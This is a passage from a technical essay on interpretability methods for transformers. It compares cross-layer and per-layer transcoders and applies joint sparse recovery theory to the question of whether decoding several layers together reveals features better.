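The same researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution was spread evenly across the model.

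Both results fit the theory, but features that truly start early and persist would also concentrate latents in early layers. The effect also isn't universal, since the most influential latents were often in later layers in Goodfire's graph for GPT-2 small on a prompt about the dates of a war.

In a case study on the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicted "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling". The latents were also active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, so they were not specific to the memorised licence. The researchers found no equivalent latents in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model relied only on memorisation.

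This is one case, and it compares transcoders that different teams trained. The CLT may have missed the feature. The researchers also concede that the model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right. The conference abstract describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original network doesn't use, so they are not a safe standard of comparison. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the network treated it like any other. Penalising differences between how the transcoder's and the network's outputs respond to small input changes removed the false latent.

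Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the network's computation, since it has to match the network after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every layer's output, but it can diverge further because one latent can predict an output that took the network several layers to compute.

### Checks by other methods

Some findings don't depend on CLTs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used ordinary neurons to repeat a case study from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku and got similar results.

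Goodfire's replication gave less clear results. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 small that, given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The most influential CLT latent instead promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only when the starting year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Together, such latents could produce the right answers on most prompts, but they divide the computation differently from the neurons.

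More groups can now run such checks. Published CLTs spare them the training, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a CLT with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not*, for example, applied ready-made CLTs from Gemma Scope 2 to a fine-tuned model. For groups that train their own, *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides code. The open-source library Circuit Tracer works with both kinds of transcoder, and users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs that trace attention, which could help show what is missed when attention patterns are held fixed.

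### A causal test of persistence

In the Dallas experiment, the California latents changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that later parts of the model use information about the state. Matching columns or active tokens cannot provide this evidence. However, the experiment doesn't establish that one feature lasted through a particular series of layers.

Suppose a CLT latent reads the residual stream at layer 4 and has decoder columns for layers 4 to 9, so the stream at layer 4 helps predict six MLP outputs. Layers 5 to 9 may be amplifying what layer 4 wrote, computing the same feature independently, or each building a new feature from the previous one. The usual intervention changes all the MLP outputs in its range at once, so it could have the same effect on the model's answer in all three cases.

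Removing only what layer 4 writes, as suggested earlier for features built by two layers, would show whether the later MLPs depend on it. But if they do, they could be amplifying one feature or computing a series of different ones.

The shortcut study proposes using direction to tell these apart, and treats a largely perpendicular output as clear evidence of a new feature. That claim seems too strong, because the 2024 crosscoder experiments suggest that MLPs often rewrite a feature along a new direction without changing its meaning. A better sign of a separate feature is that it also occurs without the first one, as the verb-list latents did outside the MIT licence.

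## When decoding several layers together is easier

Crosscoders and shared dictionaries assume that several layers together reveal a feature better than each layer does alone. Signal processing has theorems about a similar problem, joint sparse recovery, where the task is to recover several sparse codes together from their measurements when all the codes have the same support.

### Several measurements with one support

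Brain imaging was one of the first applications, according to Duarte and Eldar (2011), in *Structured Compressed Sensing*, a review of the field. Sensors outside the head record the brain's magnetic field repeatedly while the same few sources stay active at changing strengths. In the notation used here for layers,

x_l = D z_l, for l = 1 to L,

where D is known and the codes z_1 to z_L are nonzero at the same k positions. Placed side by side, the codes form a matrix Z with m rows and L columns, and only k of its rows are nonzero.

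The standard method, sum-of-norms minimisation, looks for the Z that reproduces all L vectors and has the smallest total

Σ_i ‖row i of Z‖.

A feature with strength 1 in each of four measurements adds 2 to this total, because the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2. Four features that are each active in only one measurement, with strength 1, add 4. The method therefore favours codes that use the same positions across measurements. Minimising the L1 penalty for each measurement separately does not, because the penalties sum to 4 in both cases.

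A small example shows how a shared support can help. Take five features in three dimensions. The columns d_1, d_2 and d_3 are the three axes, and d_4 = (1, 1, −1) and d_5 = (2, 1, −3), not scaled to length 1. Features 1 and 2 are active in two measurements, at strengths 1 and 1 in the first and 2 and 1 in the second:

x_1 = (1, 1, 0) = d_1 + d_2 = d_4 + d_3

x_2 = (2, 1, 0) = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_5 + 3d_3.

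Two different pairs of active features can explain each vector alone. Features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4 can produce x_1, while features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 5 can produce x_2. Only features 1 and 2 explain both vectors.

Duarte and Eldar give the exact condition for a unique answer. If s is the size of the smallest set of columns of D that are linearly dependent, the measurements determine Z whenever

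k < (s − 1 + rank of Z)/2,

and no weaker condition is enough. The rank of Z is the number of linearly independent codes. In the example, s is 4, so one measurement guarantees a unique answer only for k = 1, while two independent codes guarantee it for k = 2. If every code is a multiple of the same code, the rank is 1 and the extra measurements add nothing.

For a transformer, decoding layers together raises this condition's limit on k only slightly, because a transformer has far fewer layers than dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, s is at most 4,097. At that maximum, the limit on k is 2,048.5 for one vector and 2,060 for 24 vectors with independent codes. A single vector may already determine its code, so any large benefit must come from making the codes easier to find.

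### Worst cases and typical cases

A shared support doesn't help sum-of-norms minimisation if the solver has to succeed for every possible set of strengths. Van den Berg and Friedlander (2009), in *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements*, proved that if sum-of-norms minimisation recovers every Z on a given support, separate L1 minimisation does too. This is because "every Z" includes matrices whose columns are all identical. Eldar and Rauhut (2009), in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation*, proved the corresponding result for a single code. If L1 minimisation fails on one vector, the joint method fails on any number of copies of it.

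These results concern guarantees, and the two methods can still differ on particular inputs. Van den Berg and Friedlander constructed cases that only the joint method solves and others that only separate decoding solves. They also drew random dictionaries with 60 columns in 20 dimensions and ran 1,000 trials at each level of sparsity. With random strengths, the joint method succeeded much more often. Part of the difference arises because they counted separate decoding as successful only when it got every vector right. If it succeeds on each vector 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten vectors right only 35% of the time.

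Eldar and Rauhut explain the rest of the difference. For each inactive column of D, find the combination of active columns that comes closest to it, and let b be the list of weights in that combination. The worst-case guarantee requires the absolute weights to add up to less than 1. The typical-case guarantee requires only that

√(b_1² + b_2² + … + b_k²) ≤ α < 1

for every inactive column. Sixteen weights of 0.1 fail the first test, with a sum of 1.6, but pass the second, with a root of 0.4. If the strengths are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, the probability that the joint method fails is at most

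m · exp(−(L/2)(1/α² − ln(1/α²) − 1)).

The probability of mistaking an inactive feature for an active one falls exponentially with the number of measurements, L. Intuitively, active features can combine to resemble an inactive one in a single measurement, but rarely in all L when their strengths and signs vary from one measurement to the next.

For the best conceivable dictionary with 65,536 columns in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap test works only up to k = 33. At k = 50, a formula from Eldar and Rauhut gives α = 0.41. With seven or fewer measurements, the resulting bound on the failure probability is above 1 and therefore useless. The bound is 0.29 for eight measurements and 0.013 for ten.

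They also prove that recovery can work for k proportional to d instead of √d, if the support is random. But the constant in that theorem is so small that, for the same ideal dictionary, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of even four active features with 95% probability.

For neural network layers, the assumption about strengths matters more than these constants. In most sparse autoencoders, strengths are never negative, and a feature that persists across layers probably has similar strengths at neighbouring ones. The codes at those layers would then be close to multiples of one another, and joint decoding doesn't help in that case.

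### Different dictionaries for each measurement

Heckel and Bölcskei (2012), in *Joint Sparsity with Different Measurement Matrices*, allow each measurement to have its own known dictionary D_l. The supports are still the same, and the strengths are still random, independent and zero on average. They found that using different dictionaries usually helps, although they had expected that, if anything, it might hurt. A set of features that is hard to separate in one dictionary may be easy to separate in the others. The failure probability still falls exponentially, and the condition on α only has to hold for the root mean square over the dictionaries. For example, if four dictionaries have values of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the first fails the condition alone, but the root mean square of all four is 0.79, which meets it.

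Eldar and Rauhut mention worst-case guarantees that improve when the dictionaries differ, whereas Heckel and Bölcskei say that worst-case analysis shows no improvement for general dictionaries. Both claims can be true, because "general" includes the case where all the dictionaries are the same.

Chen, Li and Huang (2013), in *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing*, compare how many dimensions random dictionaries need. Ignoring constants, separate decoding of L vectors needs

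Lk + Lk·ln(m/k)

dimensions in total, while joint decoding needs

Lk + k·ln(m/k).

The logarithmic term comes from finding the support, which joint decoding has to do only once. With m = 65,536, k = 64 and eight vectors, separate decoding needs about 508 dimensions per vector, while joint decoding needs about 119.

The smaller figure assumes that every measurement can mix all the vectors. When each vector has its own dictionary, as layers do, the requirement also depends on how evenly strength is spread across the codes. It stays the same if the codes have equal lengths, but it can be L times larger if one code contains nearly all the strength. For eight layers, that would be about 956 dimensions per layer, more than separate decoding needs. Rescaling each layer's activation vectors, as crosscoder training usually does, should keep the codes from differing this much in total length, but it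 can't spread out the strength of a single feature that is strong at only one layer.

With enough measurements, the support can even be larger than the number of dimensions. *On the Support Recovery of Jointly Sparse Gaussian Sources using Sparse Bayesian Learning* (Khanna and Murthy, 2017) analyses a method that uses the correlations between coordinates. A space of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million correlations. But the method needs a known dictionary, uncorrelated feature strengths and independent noise of known variance. Estimating all the correlations also takes many measurements with the same support, and a transformer gives only one measurement per layer, or a few dozen per token.

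### Three assumptions about layers

None of these papers on joint sparse recovery is about layers of a neural network. The mapping below is the author's inference, not theirs.

| What the layers share | Model | What more layers can add |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary and code | x_l = Dz + error_l | averaging of errors |
| Dictionary and support | x_l = D z_l + error_l | evidence about the support, if strengths vary |
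| Code only | x_l = D_l z + error_l | new equations, if the dictionaries differ in the right way |

If the layers share both the dictionary and the code, they all contain the same vector Dz, so decoding several together helps only by reducing errors. Averaging L layers reduces independent errors by a factor of √L, so 16 layers would reduce the errors to a quarter.

If only the strengths change, the example with five features in three dimensions applies. Even a feature that doesn't change can become easier to decode, because the difference between two layers contains only the features that changed. If feature 1 stays at strength 1 and feature 2 goes from 1 to 2, then x_2 − x_1 = d_2. This identifies feature 2, and subtracting d_2 from x_1 leaves feature 1.

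ReMBo, described by Duarte and Eldar, also uses a shared dictionary and takes little computation. It adds up the vectors with random weights, decodes the sum as a single vector, and tries new weights if this fails. The sum's code almost certainly has the same support as the separate codes. Van den Berg and Friedlander show that more than k measurements don't raise the method's maximum recovery rate in theory. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer autoencoder chooses the active latents separately at each layer, so it doesn't use a shared support in this way.

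Models with separate dictionaries and a shared sparse code are older than crosscoders. *A Survey of Multi-View Representation Learning* (2016) describes them for pairs of datasets, such as two kinds of data about the same objects. Lindsey and colleagues apply the same arrangement to the layers of a transformer. Because the code is the same at every layer, one can stack the L activation vectors into a single vector of length Ld and the L dictionaries into one tall dictionary. Decoding then becomes the ordinary single-measurement problem, with more dimensions.

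The dictionaries of neighbouring layers in a transformer are not independent. If they were independent and random, decoding two layers together would have a large benefit. By the earlier rule of thumb with a constant of 2, one layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features supports about 400 active features. Two such layers, with 8,192 dimensions between them, would support about 970.

### A two-layer example

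Suppose three features have directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in layer 1, and at 0, 120 and 60 degrees in layer 2. Only feature 3 has moved. The stacked dictionary has one column per feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first coordinate | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer 1, second coordinate | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Layer 2, first coordinate | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, second coordinate | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

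In layer 2, features 1 and 2 together give (0.5, 0.87), and so does feature 3 alone. In layer 1, the pair also gives (0.5, 0.87), but feature 3 gives (−0.5, −0.87), so layer 1 separates the two cases.

Layer 1 is the earlier triangle, where adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x_1 unchanged. In layer 2, x_2 stays the same only if we add an amount to the strengths of features 1 and 2 and subtract it from that of feature 3. No nonzero change leaves both x_1 and x_2 the same, so the stacked dictionary has full rank and every code is unique, however many features are active.

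Decoding is also easy. Features 1 and 2 cancel in the difference between the layers:

x_2 − x_1 = z_3 (1, 1.73).

The first coordinate of the difference is therefore the strength of feature 3. After subtracting feature 3's contribution from x_1, one can solve for the strengths of the other two features, because their directions are independent. These steps are all linear, so a single matrix multiplication can do them. Neither layer alone allows a linear readout of all three strengths.

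Real features rarely turn by 180 degrees between layers, and smaller turns make the answer less reliable. If each coordinate has an independent error of typical size σ, the error in z_3 is about 0.7σ in this example. If feature 3 had turned by only 10 degrees, the dictionary would still have full rank, but the error would be about 8σ.

### When different directions add information

The overlap between stacked columns follows directly from the overlaps within layers. Let d_(l,i) be the direction of feature i at layer l, with length 1. The stacked column s_i has length √L, because each layer contributes 1 to its squared length. The inner product of two stacked columns is the sum of the inner products at each layer. Dividing by both lengths gives

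(s_i·s_j)/L = (d_(1,i)·d_(1,j) + … + d_(L,i)·d_(L,j))/L,

which is the average of the signed inner products. The overlap is the absolute value of this average. If the columns have different lengths, layers where both are long count more.

In the two-layer example, features 1 and 3 have an inner product of −0.5 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2, so their stacked overlap is zero. The same is true of features 2 and 3. But features 1 and 2 have an inner product of −0.5 in both layers, so μ remains 0.5. The overlap test therefore still guarantees only k = 1, even though every code is unique. A low stacked μ is thus sufficient for easy decoding but not necessary.

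If the inner products vary independently from layer to layer, their average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap would fall from 1/64 to 1/256 over 16 independent layers. If the inner products are the same in every layer, stacking the layers doesn't change the overlap. Adding a layer with large overlaps can raise μ, but if there are no errors, it can't make two distinguishable codes look the same, because extra equations can only rule codes out.

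Changing every direction is not enough to add information. Suppose a single matrix A maps each feature's direction at layer 1 to its direction at layer 2, so that D_2 = A D_1. Then

x_2 = D_2 z = A D_1 z = A x_1.

Anyone who knows x_1 and A can calculate x_2, so without errors the second layer adds no information. It also doesn't help a solver with exact constraints, because every code that fits x_1 also fits x_2. If the second layer has errors of its own, using both layers can still help, because their errors partly average out.

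The feature directions must therefore change from layer to layer in a way that no single linear map can reproduce. In the two-layer example, the three directions sum to zero in layer 1 and to (1, 1.73) in layer 2. Any linear map would keep the sum at zero, so none can turn the layer 1 directions into the layer 2 directions.

Changes in strength can have the same effect as changes in direction. If all three features keep their layer 1 directions but feature 3 is always twice as strong in layer 2, then x_2 − x_1 = z_3 d_3, which again isolates feature 3. If all three features double in strength, then x_2 = 2x_1, and subtracting x_1 doesn't isolate any of them.

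Measurements on real models give mixed evidence about whether a single map describes how features change between layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that some crosscoder latents drift much faster than others, which suggests that no single map does. But Poduval and colleagues found that an affine map predicts much of the variance at a later layer. Only the variance that the map doesn't predict can add information about the code, and that variance also includes new features and errors.

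### What a later layer can know

The stacked model ignores that each layer of a transformer computes its output from the previous layer's. Without attention, x_2 is a function of x_1, so two codes that give the same x_1 must also give the same x_2. In the two-layer example, the codes (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give x_1 = 0, but the first gives x_2 = (1, 1.73) and the second gives x_2 = 0. An MLP can't map one vector to two different outputs, so it couldn't match both dictionaries for every code.

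It could follow them for sparse codes, because with non-negative strengths and at most two active features, x_1 already determines the code. The MLP's nonlinear step can then move feature 3 to its new direction without affecting the others. The second layer adds no information in this case, but it makes decoding easier, because z_3 becomes a linear function of the two layers.

An earlier layer can still add information about a later one, since a layer may erase or merge features. In the example, layer 1 resolves the ambiguity in layer 2 between feature 3 and the other two. A later layer can add information about an earlier code only through attention, which brings it from other tokens. But this information is often a feature that was missing at the earlier layer, as when attention carries "snake" to the word "it". The two layers then have different codes, while stacking them assumes they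 share one.

### Errors and features that only some layers share

The averaging argument assumes that errors at different layers are independent. In the residual stream, whatever a dictionary misses at layer 8 mostly remains at layer 9. If the errors have the same variance at every layer and a correlation of 0.5 between any two layers, averaging 16 layers reduces their typical size to only 73% of its single-layer value, compared with 25% for independent errors. Averaging more layers could not bring it below 71%.

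An error that is identical at both layers of the example cancels in x_2 − x_1, so it doesn't affect z_3, although it still affects the other two strengths.

The noise results of Heckel and Bölcskei require only that the total error is bounded, so they allow correlated errors. Methods that learn from several views often assume more. *Generalized Conditional Gradient for Sparse Estimation* (2014) notes that one can always join two views into one vector, as stacking does, but argues that modelling them separately identifies the code more accurately when the views are independent given the code. Layers of the residual stream violate this condition because each contains most of the previous one.

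Features that start or stop between layers cause a different problem. Suppose x_1 = 0 and x_2 = (1, 1.73) in the two-layer example. With one code for both layers, the only exact solution has all three features active at strength 1. But the same vectors would also result if feature 3 alone started at layer 2 with strength 2. Sum-of-norms minimisation, which allows different strengths at each layer, would give this simpler explanation. A crosscoder with these dictionaries would mark two features as active that may not be, and the mistake would not show up as reconstruction error.

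### When the dictionaries are unknown

All the recovery theorems above assume known dictionaries, but a crosscoder has to learn its dictionaries. For exact data with one code per token, the single-layer uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use also applies to the stacked dictionary. It requires only that the stack gives different vectors for different sparse codes, which can be true even if it isn't true of any single layer. But stacking can't separate features that always occur together at the same strengths, like legal text and formal tone in the earlier example.

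There is a larger literature on learning from several views without knowing how each view mixes the underlying sources. Much of it belongs to independent component analysis (ICA), which usually relies on independent sources rather than sparse ones. One view is sometimes enough, even with more sources than observations, and Wang and Seigal (2024) give an exact condition for this in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

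*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies a setting close to a shared dictionary. It assumes that all domains have the same mixing matrix but that each domain rescales the components separately. If conditions are sufficiently diverse, the data determine the components up to order, scale and a sign that can vary by domain. The equivalent for layers would be features that keep their directions but strengthen or weaken with depth at different rates.

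Two other results allow each view to have its own mixing and some sources of its own, just as each layer may have some features of its own. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) shows that the number of shared sources can be determined from the data if the sources are not normally distributed. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) allows nonlinear mixing and proves that the shared factors can be recovered as a block. Applied to layers, this would separate the information that persists across them from the rest, but it would not identify individual features.

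These results tend to require views that differ enough from one another. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) prove that sources that are impossible to recover from a single nonlinear view can be recovered from several, if the views are noisy in sufficiently different ways. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) instead assumes that the views are independent given one hidden variable. That variable takes one value at a time, which would correspond to a layer with a single active feature.

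In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compare image and text embeddings, assuming that an image and its caption have the same code but different feature directions. They trained separate autoencoders on each kind of embedding from four models, then looked for latents that were active on matching pairs. For baseball, the activations of the image and text latents had a correlation of 0.67, but the latents' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

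Lee, Kwon and colleagues also prove that when one autoencoder uses a single set of directions for images and text, the loss is lowest if each concept gets one latent for images and another for text. This holds when features are very sparse and there are at least twice as many latents as concepts. With fewer latents, different directions have to share one. Forcing a concept's image and text directions into the same latent makes the codes agree but worsens reconstruction. This is an argument against using a single dictionary across layers when features drift. It does not show that a crosscoder is better, because the paper's solution is to train separate autoencoders and match their latents afterwards.

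### The missing test

No published experiment seems to plant features across several layers, vary how they drift, and compare joint with separate decoding. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, a crosscoder recovered fewer planted features than TopK autoencoders did. This suggests that reading several layers may not always help, but it does not show how the result depends on drift. The toy model of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues plants features in two models instead of in several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer network to test whether a transcoder finds a known mechanism, not whether a second layer makes features easier to recover.

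Tests for single layers are much more developed than tests across layers. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) criticises toy experiments for typically using fewer than ten features. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions, on which researchers train dictionaries of 4,096 latents. They also report Chanin's finding that the latents' directions best match the planted ones at one sparsity level, while their activity matches best at a different level. A test across layers would therefore have to score directions and activity separately.

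Such a test could start by giving a solver the true dictionaries, so that errors in learning them could not affect the result. If one rotation moves all the features, the second layer should help only by averaging errors. If each feature moves in its own way, recovery should improve the more they move. The researchers could then add correlated errors and features that start halfway through, before replacing the known dictionaries with learned ones.

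The test should also include a crosscoder's own one-pass encoder, because the theorems are about solvers that search for the best code for each input. Nelson and colleagues note that in 2010 Gregor and LeCun needed a specialised recurrent network to imitate such a search, even though they could train it on correct codes. One pass is enough in the two-layer example because the four stacked dimensions hold only three features, but it may not be enough when there are more features than stacked dimensions.

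### Less data or less compute

Joint sparse recovery reduces the number of dimensions needed to decode one token. A transformer's dimensions are fixed, so a decoder could instead handle more active features or larger errors. The recovery theorems don't cover how many tokens it takes to learn the dictionaries.

A single dictionary for all layers could reduce that number. With 18 layers, a feature that occurs on ten training tokens provides 180 activation vectors for the same column. But the vectors for one token are similar and share errors, so they provide much less information than 180 separate examples.

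A crosscoder has no such advantage in the number of directions it learns. Demou and colleagues point out that it has as many weights as L autoencoders of the same size. For eight layers of 1,024 dimensions and 16,384 latents, that is about 268 million weights, compared with 34 million for a single shared autoencoder. For the feature that occurs on ten tokens, each column has only ten examples to learn from, but the layers share evidence about which tokens those are. If the feature is hard to detect at layer 8 but easy at layer 12, activations at layer 12 can identify the tokens to use for learning the layer 8 column.

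Each extra layer increases compute by adding weights to train and vectors to process, even when it makes the code easier to find. In the 18-layer experiment, crosscoders needed fewer latents than separate autoencoders to reach the same loss, but at large budgets they needed about twice the compute. An iterative joint solver would add more computation for every token. Joint decoding might therefore be worth the extra compute for rare features, because more text containing them is hard to find, but not for common features that can already be found from a single layer.
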